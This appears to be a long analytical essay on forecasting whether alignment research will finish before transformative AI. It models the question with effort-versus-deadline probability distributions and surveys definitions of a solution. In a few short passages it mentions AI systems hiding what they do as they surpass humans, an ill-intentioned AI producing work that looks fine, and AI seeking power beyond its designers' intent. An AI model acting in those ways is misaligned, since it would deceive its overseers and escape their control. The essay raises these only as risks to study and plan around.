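# Estimating the chance that alignment research finishes before transformative AI arrives

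## The question and its inputs

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. Research on it began about 25 years ago and is not finished. Many forecasters expect transformative AI within years or decades, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people who worry about its risks try to estimate whether alignment research will finish first.

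One way to answer is to state a probability directly. A question on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asked whether anyone would solve the "control problem" (an older name for roughly the same task) before the first "weakly general" AI, and in autumn 2024 the forecast stood at 1%. That number is hard to use on its own because it might reflect a belief that alignment is very hard, that general AI is very close, or that people will never agree on what a solution looks like. Without knowing the reasoning behind it, a reader can't tell how much to change the estimate when new evidence appears on any of these points.

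The other way is to split the question into parts and put a number on each. Few people have published such a calculation, and most of the inputs are judgements.

### Required effort and available effort

The parts fit into one inequality:

*D* ≤ *N*(*T*)

*D* is the required effort, the total amount of research needed to solve alignment, counted from the start of the field. *N*(*t*) is the cumulative effort, all the research the field has done by date *t*. *T* is the date transformative AI arrives. The research finishes in time if *N*(*T*), the cumulative effort by that date, is at least *D*.

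The unit on both sides is the researcher-year, which is one year of work by one full-time researcher of ordinary productivity in the field. Ten such people working for three years do thirty researcher-years. This unit separates the amount of work from how fast people get through it. Calendar years would be simpler, but an estimate in calendar years assumes a field of a particular size. McAleese (2022) used calendar years in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, putting the risk of an existential catastrophe from superhuman AI at 50% if someone built it in 2022. McAleese guessed that each year of alignment research would reduce that risk by about one percentage point, and so estimated that solving the problem would take about 50 years. McAleese also lists the number of researchers among the things that change the pace, because many people can work on subproblems in parallel. Counting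 in researcher-years assumes that more people always help, even though some research steps must be done in sequence.

If *D*, *N* and *T* were known, we could check the inequality with simple arithmetic. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, comes close to doing this. It puts the effort so far at very roughly 10,000 researcher-years and guesses that the job is about 10% done, which implies a *D* of 100,000. With the field growing about 20% a year, cumulative effort in five years would be about two and a half times today's, or 25,000, a quarter of what the job needs. The post also gives a more optimistic estimate, that the job is 20% done if we exclude detailed work that AI systems might take over. Cumulative effort would then reach half of what the job needs, so the field would miss a five-year deadline under either estimate.

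The arithmetic is correct, but the post calls the 10% a gut feeling, and the five years are the low end of a guess that runs to twenty. With a *D* of 20,000, the same calculation would give a comfortable yes. Someone this unsure about the inputs needs a way to carry the uncertainty through to the answer.

### Putting probabilities on both sides

Suppose a woman has to clear out her late aunt's house before the buyer collects the keys. She hasn't looked in the attic. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the job takes 3 days, 30% that it takes 6, 20% that it takes 10 and 20% that it takes 20. The buyer has been vague and is equally likely to come in 5 days or in 12. Each of these estimates is a probability distribution, which is a list of possible values with probabilities that add up to 100%.

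She needs the running totals of the first list, called cumulative probabilities, because she only cares whether the job is finished by the time the buyer comes. The chance that the job takes at most 3 days is 30%, at most 6 days 60%, at most 10 days 80%, and at most 20 days 100%. Her chance of being ready is therefore 30% if the buyer comes in 5 days and 80% if the buyer comes in 12. Each date has a 50% chance, so her overall chance is half of 30% plus half of 80%, which is 55%.

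She is slightly more likely than not to meet the deadline. Comparing averages would have wrongly suggested a narrow miss, because the average job length is 8.7 days and the average deadline is 8.5 days away.

The alignment calculation has the same steps. For each possible arrival date, work out the cumulative effort by then, look up the cumulative probability that the required effort is no larger, multiply by the probability of that date, and add up the results:

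P(*D* ≤ *N*(*T*)) = Σ P(*T* = *t*) × *F*(*N*(*t*))

Here *F*(*x*) is the probability that *D* is at most *x*, and the sum runs over the possible dates *t*. In this form the sum is correct only if *D* and *T* are independent, meaning that learning one would not change the probabilities you assign to the other. Independence seems a safe assumption for the house, since the buyer's plans have nothing to do with what is in the attic. It is much less safe for AI, because the same facts about how the technology works could affect both how soon it arrives and how hard it is to align.

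A 20% chance that *D* is below some figure describes a person's state of knowledge, and two well-informed people can give different probabilities. Unlike casino odds, these probabilities can't be checked by repeated trials, because nobody can rerun the history of alignment research and count the successes.

### The inputs in order

*D* is undefined until someone says what counts as finished. McAleese suggests treating alignment as solved when the risk from the arrival of superhuman AI has dropped to about 1 in 1,000. Someone who would accept 1 in 20 is asking for less work and should use a smaller *D*, even if they agree with McAleese about every technical fact.

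The next input is the difficulty prior, which is the probability distribution a person assigns to the required effort. Cotton-Barratt (2015) observed in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, their probabilities tend to spread over several orders of magnitude. Such a distribution often has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of very large values shrinks so slowly that extreme difficulty is never negligible. In the house example, suppose the worst case is asbestos in the attic, so that the 20% chance of a 20-day job becomes a 20% chance of a 200-day job. The average length rises from under 9 days to almost 45, but her chance of being ready stays at 55%, because she would have missed both deadlines in that case anyway. The chance of finishing in time depends on the total probability of jobs too long to finish, and making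 those jobs even longer doesn't change it.

A difficulty prior can also contain point masses, which are lumps of probability on single outcomes. Ordinary AI development might produce aligned systems without any dedicated research, a possibility called alignment by default, or the problem might have no solution that any amount of research could find. A smooth curve over researcher-years doesn't naturally include either possibility, so anyone who takes them seriously has to add them separately.

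Of the inputs listed, the effort done so far is the closest to a measurement, because the work has already happened. The total still depends on whom one counts. *How hard a problem is alignment* collected several rough estimates from language models, which started from a published count of safety researchers and scaled it up to include academics, part-timers and others the count had left out. The post's final range is 3,600 to 27,000 researcher-years, and its figure of 10,000 is roughly the geometric mean of the two ends.

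The next input is the amount of research still to be done before transformative AI arrives. The human part depends on how many people work in the field and how fast that number grows. The rest is AI labour, meaning research that AI systems do, expressed in equivalent human researcher-years. Estimating AI labour requires a conversion rate as well as a quantity, and an error in the rate could be larger than the entire human contribution.

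Because the field grows, a later arrival date means more work per year as well as more years. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how much total work AI safety would receive if human-level AI came in 20 to 70 years rather than within 20. All five respondents expected more work in the later case, with answers from 1.4 to 30 times as much and a median of 10. These were quick guesses made without discussion, so the wide spread is unsurprising.

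The last input is the timeline distribution, a forecast that gives a probability to each possible arrival date. Published forecasts exist, but seldom for exactly the event one wants. In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first weakly general AI was September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. For the first general AI, which has to meet a more demanding test, the median was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. Neither event is quite the same as transformative AI. Using one rather than the other as the deadline moves the median by about three years, even if everyone agrees about the pace of progress.

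### A running example

A set of round numbers makes the calculation easier to follow. All of them are illustrative.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Effort done so far | 5,000 researcher-years |
| Current rate of work | 1,000 researcher-years a year |
| Growth in that rate | 25% a year |
| Required effort, *D* | Log-uniform from 5,000 to 5 million researcher-years |
| Arrival of transformative AI | In 2 years: 40%; in 5 years: 30%; in 10 years: 20%; in 20 years: 10% |

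A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to each doubling of a quantity within a range. The range from 5,000 to 5 million spans a factor of a thousand, or just under ten doublings, so each doubling gets about 10%. A *D* between 5,000 and 10,000 is as likely as a *D* between 2.5 million and 5 million, although the second interval is 500 times as wide. The range starts at 5,000 because the field has already done that much and the problem is still unsolved.

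The example begins by assuming, for simplicity, that humans do all the work and that *D* and *T* are independent. The difficulty prior has no point masses, so alignment is certain to take more work than the field has already done, but at most 5 million researcher-years. The example also assumes that transformative AI will arrive on one of four dates, all within 20 years.

*How hard a problem is alignment* estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over about 200 years, and that rocketry took 3.3 to 3.7 million person-years from its beginnings to the end of the Apollo programme. The example's range for *D* therefore starts below the steam-engine estimate and ends a little above the rocketry one. Both are rough estimates from a language model, so they help a reader picture the range but do little to justify it. The example's figure of 5,000 researcher-years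 already done is towards the low end of the post's range, and its 25% growth rate is a little higher than the post's 20%. The example's arrival probabilities are not taken from a forecast.

### Where the calculation comes from

The idea predates most of the estimates. Cotton-Barratt set out a general model for problems of unknown difficulty in 2014, and a year later combined it with an uncertain deadline to compare safety work aimed at early and late AI, without asking how likely the work was to finish. In 2022, people tried to apply the idea to alignment as a whole. One group compared a guessed date for a solution with a public forecast of general AI, and reported that nobody seemed to have made an explicit forecast of when researchers would solve alignment. That was close to true, though McAleese published the 50-year guess in August of that year. By 2025, people had started to include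 AI labour in the calculation. The most recent related work is Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic theory paper on whether a regulator can promise both a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on how long AI development is delayed.

Gan considers a narrower case, a single AI lab dividing its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, but the same inequality applies. In the paper's numerical scenario, safety knowledge has to cut the danger from the final model by a factor of about 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings. With all the lab's computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes 17.2 months. The regulator can allow 30 months. The promise fails if safety research turns out less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, and even at 0.57 the lab would have no computing power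 left to build the model. Gan asks how low that productivity could go before the two promises clash, and does not give it a probability distribution. The scenario's value comes from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, because, as Gan writes, "Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard."

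## Deciding what counts as finished

Alignment research has no obvious test for being finished, unlike the woman's job of clearing her aunt's house, which is done when the house is empty and the buyer can walk through and agree. Someone who gives a 30% chance that *D* is below 50,000 researcher-years is making four assumptions, all open to challenge: that some amount of work would solve the problem, that people could tell when they had solved it, that what counts as a solution won't change while they work, and that researcher-years are a sensible measure of the work required.

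### Whether there is a finishing line

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives one of the more careful definitions in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025). He considers the problem solved once people have built superintelligent AI agents (far better than human experts at almost any intellectual task) and can safely get the main benefits of their abilities, without a "loss of control" along the way. He uses that term for an outcome in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and become the dominant actors on the planet. His threshold for a solution is blurry, but it still makes sense to ask how much research it would take to reach it.

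Carlsmith also describes ways to escape disaster without solving the problem. People *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They *handle* it if they build such agents and stay safe, but can use them only for a few tasks, such as mathematics research, or only under very tight restrictions. In both cases there is no catastrophe even though the research hasn't finished in time, so somebody who puts the chance of finishing at 20% can consistently put the chance of disaster below 80%.

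Finishing alignment research doesn't guarantee safety either. In one version of the race, capabilities research finishes when someone builds an AI able to cause an existential catastrophe, and alignment research finishes when someone knows how to align that AI. Everyone loses if alignment finishes second, and everyone can still lose later if it finishes first, because more powerful systems will follow and alignment has to keep up with them. Catching up could also get harder once AI systems do most of the research in both fields. Both would speed up, so alignment could close a gap only if it gained more from the automation or got a larger share of it.

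In the race picture, the chance of finishing in time is an upper limit on the chance that things go well. Once we include Carlsmith's other ways of avoiding catastrophe, it is neither an upper nor a lower limit. P(*D* ≤ *N*(*T*)) is the probability of finishing in time, and we need further assumptions to derive a probability of catastrophe from it.

### Whether anyone would know

Researchers might also believe they had finished when they hadn't. This is the main worry in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). They give the example of astronomy, where scholars agreed for many centuries that the Sun went round the Earth and began to change their minds in earnest only after Galileo's telescope showed moons circling Jupiter. Yudkowsky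 and Soares think a scientific field usually settles on a wrong answer and then runs into evidence against it. With superintelligence, that evidence would be an AI that kills everyone. They think researchers could probably solve alignment in a hundred years with unlimited retries, but probably not in three hundred years without retries.

The calculation can take this in by separating belief from truth. Let *B* be the effort at which the field agrees that it has finished, and let *q* be the probability that the field is right when it agrees. The chance that researchers have finished in time and know it is then

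P(*B* ≤ *N*(*T*)) × *q*

If the field has a 40% chance of agreeing before the deadline that the research is finished, and the probability *q* that such an agreement is right is 50%, then the chance that the research really is finished in time is 20%. An estimate that treats the experts' agreement as sufficient in effect sets *q* to 1.

We can't estimate *q* from one episode in the history of astronomy. Its value depends a lot on how well lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones. Developers can retry with models too weak to take over the world, and optimists expect them to learn from each failure, as engineers learn from a bridge that falls down. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a much smarter AI to behave too differently for those lessons to be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who is less pessimistic and puts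 the chance of things going really badly at 25%. He also thinks problems are especially likely when AI systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because they then have many more options, including ways to hide what they are doing. If he is right, developers won't get the most important evidence until that transition.

### Whether the target keeps still

A method that works on today's models may fail on much more capable ones, so the required effort, *D*(*c*), depends on the capability *c* of the AI we want to align. The simple inequality fixes *c* at the capability of whatever system arrives on date *T*. If alignment also has to hold afterwards, *N*(*t*) has to stay at or above *D*(*c*(*t*)) on every later date, and perhaps no finite amount of work would be enough for all of them.

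Several of the stricter standards that Carlsmith rejects have this problem. "Safety at all scales" would mean being able to build even the most powerful AI agents possible without losing control of them. "Permanent safety" would mean never losing control at all. He doesn't think people should try to plan for either now, because the first superintelligent systems could help. If those systems tried their hardest and couldn't find a safe way to go further, people working alone wouldn't have found one either. His definition therefore fixes *c* at the lowest level that counts as superintelligence.

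That is a reasonable choice as long as the deadline refers to the same kind of system. Comparing the effort needed to align a superintelligence with the arrival date of the first general AI makes the deadline too early. A Metaculus question on the control problem had roughly this problem, since a solution that came after the first general AI but before superintelligence would count as a failure. According to the Metaculus essay *AI safety and timelines* (2022), forecasters gave a 10% chance of a solution in time. They also expected superintelligence about six months after general AI, so the difference hardly mattered to them, though it would matter a great deal to someone who expected a ten-year gap.

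Effort is the right unit only if more of it finishes the research sooner. Suppose a solution depends on experiments with a kind of model that nobody will build until 2029. Then 50,000 researcher-years before 2029 might not be enough, while 10,000 might be if a good part of them came later. *D* would depend on when capable AI arrives, so *D* and *T* would no longer be independent. Researcher-years can still serve as a rough measure, even if adding people doesn't speed up some of the work.

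### The argument that alignment can't be finished

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, rejects the idea that alignment can be finished. The argument starts from an ambiguity in "misaligned", which can mean that a system departed from a target fixed in advance or just that things turned out badly. Under the second meaning, almost any harm can later become evidence of misalignment. Großmann imagines an AI in the year 2000 that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That AI would have been aligned by the standards of 2000, but if transformers did great harm, people judging by results could call it misaligned decades later.

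So the target has to be fixed in advance, and Großmann thinks nobody can do that properly for "human values". People disagree about what the target should be, and their behaviour only partly reveals what they want. Their wants also change, partly because of AI. If people who talk to AI systems every day become more willing to let those systems act on their own, the systems have shifted the standard people judge them by.

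Großmann then argues, drawing partly on impossibility results from computer science, that even if we had a fixed target, nobody could guarantee in general that a system would meet it. Even a tiny failure rate would produce many failures over millions of uses. A group of aligned systems also isn't necessarily aligned as a group. In one experiment that Großmann cites, organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. Großmann concludes that AI safety is an ongoing task, and that waiting for a solution could delay measures people need now. On this view, *D* has no value, so we can't give it a probability distribution.

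A forecaster can reply by choosing a smaller target and giving it a date. Nobody will finish making roads safe, but we can still estimate the probability that a country will have fewer than 1,000 road deaths in 2035. Großmann agrees that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Defining alignment by what developers or users intend, instead of by human values in general, also removes much of the disagreement about values. Großmann points out that intentions can be ambiguous too, but Carlsmith argues that they are usually clear in the cases that matter most. If a company's rules, read literally, implied that its AI should start killing everyone in some situation the company had never thought of, we could still say that the company didn't intend it.

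Großmann answers that we can't list the catastrophic cases in advance, because small changes in a complex society can build on each other in ways that are hard to foresee. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat a narrow target as a guarantee of safety. We can still forecast when researchers will reach such a target, but reaching one that is easier to define may make us less safe than reaching one that is harder to define.

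### Why a difficulty scale doesn't give researcher-years

People often call alignment "easy" or "hard" without defining a scale. The best-developed scale is in Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023). Each level is a possible answer to what would be enough to align transformative AI. At level 1, AI systems turn out well with no special effort. At level 2, careful training on human ratings of their behaviour is enough. Level 4 needs methods for supervising work that unaided humans can't judge, and level 6 needs tools that look inside the AI for signs of deception. At level 7, researchers have to run dangerous experiments on systems that routinely defeat oversight. Level 9 means giving up on deep learning, the technology behind all current leading models, and at level 10 alignment is impossible.

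Martin describes the scale as ordinal, meaning that it ranks the levels but doesn't measure the distances between them. He suspects big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8, but says he doesn't know how technically difficult each level will be. Research on looking inside models could prove much easier than supervising superhuman work, although it sits higher on the scale. The level needed also depends on the AI. Martin guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, needed something between levels 2 and 3, and that its successor might need level 5.

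A follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), explains in more detail what determines the level: how developers build the AI, what task they want it to do, and the amount and complexity of feedback it needs before it does the task as intended. The same amount of progress takes much more effort at level 7 than at level 3, and checking whether a method has worked also takes more resources. The follow-up doesn't estimate any of this in researcher-years, but it does sketch how different people might spread their probability over the ten levels. One curve, which it describes as typical of the stated views of many AI labs, has most of its weight on the easy levels and a little on the very hard ones.

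That curve looks like a difficulty prior, but it needs a conversion before anyone can compare it with *N*(*T*):

*F*(*x*) = Σ P(level *k*) × P(*D* ≤ *x* | level *k*)

For each level *k*, a forecaster has to estimate the probability that *x* researcher-years would be enough if the world is at that level. Two forecasters could both be sure the world is at level 6 and still disagree about whether this means 20,000 researcher-years or 2 million. Comparisons with past projects avoid this problem because the costs of those projects can be estimated. *How hard a problem is alignment* puts the Apollo programme at roughly $200 billion in today's money, so an "Apollo-sized" problem has at least a rough size.

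### Three definitions that someone could use

The group that compared a guessed solution date with a forecast of general AI in 2022 also suggested using an expert panel to define a solution. Fifteen recognised AI safety experts would state how confident they are that transformative AI built with a proposed method would increase human flourishing, if someone released it within five years and nobody interfered maliciously. The method passes if their average confidence is above a chosen level, such as 75%, 85% or 95%. Under this definition, *D* measures the work needed to convince the panel.

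An average can hide disagreement. If twelve experts are 99% confident and the other three are 30% confident, the average is just over 85%, so the method would pass at that level even though a fifth of the panel expects it to fail. The choice of experts matters too, because alignment researchers don't all agree. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 of them. The most common response to the statement that research was on track to solve alignment before general AI was "somewhat disagree", with many researchers on either side. The wording of a question can also change the answers. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* (2026) put questions to a real panel of 15 alignment researchers and then to readers of an online forum. One reader complained that their answers could range from strongly disagree to strongly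 agree depending on the definitions.

**A safe handover.** Humans might not need to do all the work. Martin reports that the alignment researcher Jan Leike and his colleagues think we only need a method good enough to align an AI that can then automate alignment research. Carlsmith sees a case for a similar early milestone, safe help from AI systems that are not yet superintelligent but could greatly improve the situation. *D* is then the work needed before people can safely leave the rest to AI, which could be much less than the work needed to align a superintelligence. Under this definition, *N* has to exclude AI labour after the handover, since that labour doesn't help to reach it.

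Reaching this smaller *D* also achieves less, because alignment is still unsolved at the handover and the AI systems may have only months to solve it. It would be easy to see that AI systems had taken over the research, but much harder to agree that this was safe, because an AI with bad intentions could produce work that looks fine.

**An acceptable level of risk.** Alignment research may have no finish line, with each piece of work just making catastrophe a little less likely. McAleese, for example, guesses that it lowers the risk by one percentage point a year. One set of answers to Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) put the risk at 50% if general AI arrives before 2030, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s and 15% if it arrives between 2060 and the end of the century. On those numbers, the risk would still be too high in 2099 for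 someone who would accept no more than 5%.

If risk falls as work continues, *D* depends on how much risk someone chooses to accept. Suppose the risk is 50% after the 5,000 researcher-years of the running example. It might then halve each time the total effort doubles, or with every further 10,000 researcher-years. The second curve is closer to Gan's scenario, where each halving takes the same amount of work. Both curves are made up for illustration.

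| Acceptable risk | *D* if each doubling of total effort halves the risk | *D* if each further 10,000 researcher-years halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 50,000 | about 38,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 million | about 95,000 |
| 1 in 2 million | 5 billion | about 204,000 |

Going from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies *D* by 50 on the first curve and by about 2.5 on the second. The last row is a reduction on the scale that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has called for. Transformer quotes him as saying that companies need to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to match what people accept from nuclear reactors. On the first curve, the last row's millionfold reduction would take more than half the people on Earth working for a year.

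A gradually falling risk and an uncertain threshold can give exactly the same numbers. If missing the threshold always meant catastrophe, the chance that it lies beyond the work done so far, 1 − *F*(*N*), would fall as *N* grows, just as a gradual risk does. McAleese's one point a year could describe steady improvement or a single breakthrough that is equally likely to come in any year. The difference matters if research stops early, because doing 90% of the work gets most of the benefit if the risk falls gradually but may get none if there is a threshold.

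### A test for published estimates

A simple test of whether an estimate has a definite meaning is whether two people who disagree about AI could agree afterwards that the field had or had not reached *D*.

A question can pass this test and still measure the wrong thing. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, which is about aligning superintelligence and has a deadline of June 2027, stood at 1% in June 2026. Anyone will be able to check whether OpenAI made the announcement, but the company could make it and be wrong. In Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025), forecasters predict the share of experts who will think the methods of the day are good enough. This is closer to the real question, and a survey can settle it. The median forecast fell from about 30% in early 2025 to about 20%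 by June 2026. *Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase AI capabilities?*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, relies mainly on the verdict of three leading AIs, which would be judging a plan for keeping systems like themselves safe.

Another Manifold market does worse on the test. *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* was about an OpenAI project to solve the "core technical challenges" of aligning superintelligence. Traders disagreed about whether this meant the challenges as Yudkowsky saw them or as OpenAI did. One trader suggested that if it meant Yudkowsky's, the answer might already be no, because OpenAI was perhaps working on something else.

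McAleese's standard of a 1 in 1,000 risk is precise, but it fails too, because superhuman AI arrives only once and nobody can observe the risk. We would have to rely on a panel or an audit instead. Someone who thought the risk was 1 in 1,000 and someone who thought it was 1 in 20 would both expect to survive, so survival wouldn't settle which of them was right.

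## Choosing a probability distribution for the total effort

Even with an agreed definition of solving alignment, nobody knows whether *D* is 10,000 researcher-years or 3 million, so the difficulty prior has to spread probability over that whole range. Cotton-Barratt's 2014 model is a good place to start, because he designed it for problems whose difficulty people can't guess even to the nearest factor of ten.

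### A threshold of unknown size

The model treats a problem as completely unsolved until people have put *D* units of effort into it, and completely solved from then on. We don't know *D* in advance, so our probability of success rises gradually with effort instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at a single point.

Cotton-Barratt has in mind problems that people need to solve only once and can't easily compare with others of similar size, such as building an economical fusion reactor. Giving a laptop to every child is also hard, but it is a known task repeated many times, so we can estimate the cost fairly well. Splitting a research problem into parts is only of limited help, because one part may account for nearly all the difficulty. A field that has solved nine of its ten subproblems could still have most of its work ahead.

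The model ignores luck and treats all effort as interchangeable. Cotton-Barratt doubts that either simplification changes our expectations much. Großmann would object to the more basic assumption that alignment research is finished once total effort reaches some threshold, since an ongoing task has no such threshold.

Cotton-Barratt also offers a rough test: you don't know the order of magnitude of *D* if, for every value *X*, you put at most 30% on *D* lying between *X* and 10*X*. The running example narrowly fails, because its range from 5,000 to 5 million has a third of the probability in each factor of ten. But the test applies to beliefs held before the work begins. A starting range from 500 to 5 million would have had 25% in each factor of ten and passed.

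### Two priors for someone who knows very little

If you know nothing about the scale of a problem, your prior should have the same shape whether you count in researcher-years or researcher-months. Only power laws have this property, so the probability density of *D* must be proportional to 1/*D*^(1+α) for some α.

If α is 0, every doubling of *D* gets the same probability. There are infinitely many doublings, so the total would exceed 100% unless the forecaster chooses a lowest and a highest plausible value. With those bounds, the prior is a log-uniform distribution. If α is above 0, each doubling gets less probability than the one before, so the prior needs only a lower bound, and the forecaster can use the effort that has already failed. This gives a Pareto distribution, a power law whose tail is heavier when α is smaller.

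Cotton-Barratt thinks beliefs about the total effort probably have a hump in the middle on a log scale, and he doubts that anyone's are flat. He still uses the log-uniform distribution because it is easy to work with and, in his illustration, stays within about a factor of two of the humped curve over the central range.

Call the lowest plausible value *x* and the highest *y*. On a log scale the range has length ln(*y*/*x*), and by the time effort reaches *z* the field has covered ln(*z*/*x*) of it. The chance of success by then is the fraction covered:

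P(*D* ≤ *z*) = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

Each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance that the research finishes, because *D* is equally likely to lie in any of them. In the running example, that amount is ln 2 / ln 1,000, or 10 percentage points. But the last doubling takes 500 times as much work as the first, so an average researcher-year in it adds 1/500 as much.

If the field has done *z* researcher-years of work without solving the problem, *D* must be above *z*, so we remove the probability below *z* and scale up the rest to total 100%. The forecaster who started with a range of 500 to 5 million gave a 25% chance of success by 5,000. That didn't happen, and the remaining 75% covers three factors of ten, which now get a third each. So the chance of success by 50,000, given no success by 5,000, is one third. A forecaster whose range started at 50 instead of 500 would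 get the same answer, because the update removes everything below 5,000.

The same reasoning gives the chance that one more researcher-year solves the problem after *z* have failed:

- log-uniform: 1 / (*z* · ln(*y*/*z*))
- Pareto: α / *z*

For the log-uniform, we divide the slope of P(*D* ≤ *z*), which is 1/(*z* · ln(*y*/*x*)), by the chance that the problem is still unsolved at *z*, which is ln(*y*/*z*)/ln(*y*/*x*). This gives 1/(*z* · ln(*y*/*z*)). For the Pareto, the chance that *D* exceeds a larger *n*, given that it exceeds *z*, is (*z*/*n*)^α, which starts to fall at a rate of α/*z* as *n* rises from *z*. Both results contain 1/*z*, so if total effort is ten times larger, an extra researcher-year is roughly a tenth as likely to succeed.

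In the running example, the next researcher-year has about a 1 in 34,500 chance of solving alignment, and the next 1,000 together have a 2.6% chance. These estimates may be too high. Cotton-Barratt points out that we can be almost certain another $100 today won't finish fusion, because we can see that no solution is that close. He thinks this kind of error has little effect on decisions about how much extra effort to fund. It matters more here because the running example puts a 40% chance on transformative AI arriving in two years. Someone who is sure that alignment won't be solved within two years should put less probability on the low end of the curve.

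### Four shapes compared

Another common choice is the lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a log scale. It suits someone who has a central guess and some idea of how far off it might be, or who thinks of difficulty as the product of many independent factors.

The other is a logistic, an S-shaped curve on a log scale. Davidson uses one version in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report on when AI will match people at virtually any cognitive task. Davidson treats research as a series of trials that all have the same unknown chance of success. In the simplest case, the probability of success within *n* trials is *n*/(β + *n*), where β is the number of trials that gives a 50% chance.

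In the table, all four distributions assume no success by 5,000 researcher-years and give a one-third chance of success by 50,000. The Pareto has an α of 0.18. The lognormal has a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The logistic treats each researcher-year as a trial and has a β of 85,000. These parameter values are only illustrative.

| Shape | Solved by 10,000 | By 50,000 | By 500,000 | Needs more than 5 million | Chance that the next doubling succeeds, if unsolved at 500,000 |
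|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 10% | 33% | 67% | 0% | 30% |
| Pareto | 11% | 33% | 56% | 30% | 11% |
| Lognormal | 7% | 33% | 75% | 4% | 35% |
| Logistic | 5% | 33% | 85% | 2% | 46% |

The last column is a good basis for choosing between them, because it shows how a long run of failure should change your estimate. With the Pareto, the chance of success in the next doubling is always 11%, however long the run of failure. Davidson thinks this is reasonable late on, when the failures are the main reason for pessimism, but not at the start. If we apply the same rule to calendar time, a field in its second year is as likely to succeed that year as a field with 30 years behind it is to succeed in the next 30. But even before anyone began, we should have expected an ambitious project to take more than two years.

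With the log-uniform, each doubling of effort that fails makes the next one more likely to succeed. After 2.5 million researcher-years without success, the forecaster would be certain that the next doubling would succeed. That is absurd unless there is a real reason *D* can't exceed 5 million, and Davidson thinks people should use uniform distributions only when they have such an end point. The log-uniform is safer if every plausible deadline comes long before the field gets near the upper end.

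The lognormal has a milder form of the same problem. Davidson would accept a lognormal for researcher-years only if something limits how hard alignment could be. The logistic starts slowest, which fits the view that no solution is close. Its chance of success per doubling of effort then rises and levels off near 50%.

The logistic has a heavier tail than the lognormal in the mathematical sense, but it puts less probability above 5 million researcher-years. It overtakes the lognormal only at around 200 million, which is too far out to affect the chance of finishing in time.

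### When part of the difficulty is known

We may know how much effort part of the work needs even when we don't know the total. Suppose the effort to find a solution to alignment is log-uniform from 5,000 to 5 million researcher-years, and any solution then needs 20,000 researcher-years of routine testing. Compared with a total that is log-uniform over the same range, the chance of finishing within 25,000 researcher-years drops from 23% to zero. The chance of finishing within 50,000 drops from 33% to 26%, and the chance of finishing within several million hardly changes. A known minimum therefore mainly reduces the chance of meeting a short deadline.

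A comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 forum post, gives a case where the log-uniform distribution is wrong. When COVID appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, so the distribution would have implied that going from $1 million to $2 million was as useful as going from $100 billion to $200 billion. This was clearly wrong, because $2 million can't deliver a vaccine to billions of people. The commenter calls equal value per doubling an "ignorance prior" that people should drop if they know something about the structure of the problem.

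A slow method that is sure to work would put an upper limit on *D*. If people knew how to align AI by brute force in 500,000 researcher-years, *D* couldn't be higher than that. The one-third of the probability that was above 500,000 would move to exactly 500,000, and the chances of finishing with less effort would stay the same. Alignment has no agreed method of this kind.

### Where α might come from

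Few people have an intuition for α, and Cotton-Barratt thinks the width of a log-uniform range is easier to judge. It helps to convert α into the chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds, which is 1 − 2^(−α).

Laplace's rule of succession gives an α of 1. If something has failed *n* times and never succeeded, the rule gives it a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding next time. For large *n* that is close to 1/*n*, so the chance of a success before the number of attempts doubles is about 50%. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, used the rule as one of three arguments for a Pareto distribution. MIRI's *New Paper*, the institute's announcement of their work, explains that they wanted to predict when people would know how much progress was still needed, rather than when general AI would arrive. This is like predicting when a plane starts to taxi instead of when it takes off.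 A Pareto arguably suits that event better than it suits *D*, because until it happens we are mostly ignorant of how much progress is needed.

We can also estimate α from history. If a field's total effort grows at a steady rate *g*, and each year has the same chance *λ* of producing the solution, then *D* has a Pareto distribution with α = *λ*/*g*. The best-studied data of this kind come from mathematics. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) collected 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which 60 had been settled. A 1% chance of being settled each year fitted the data reasonably well. They had no count of mathematicians, so they used world population as a stand-in, which had grown by about 2% a year. This gives an α of about 0.5.

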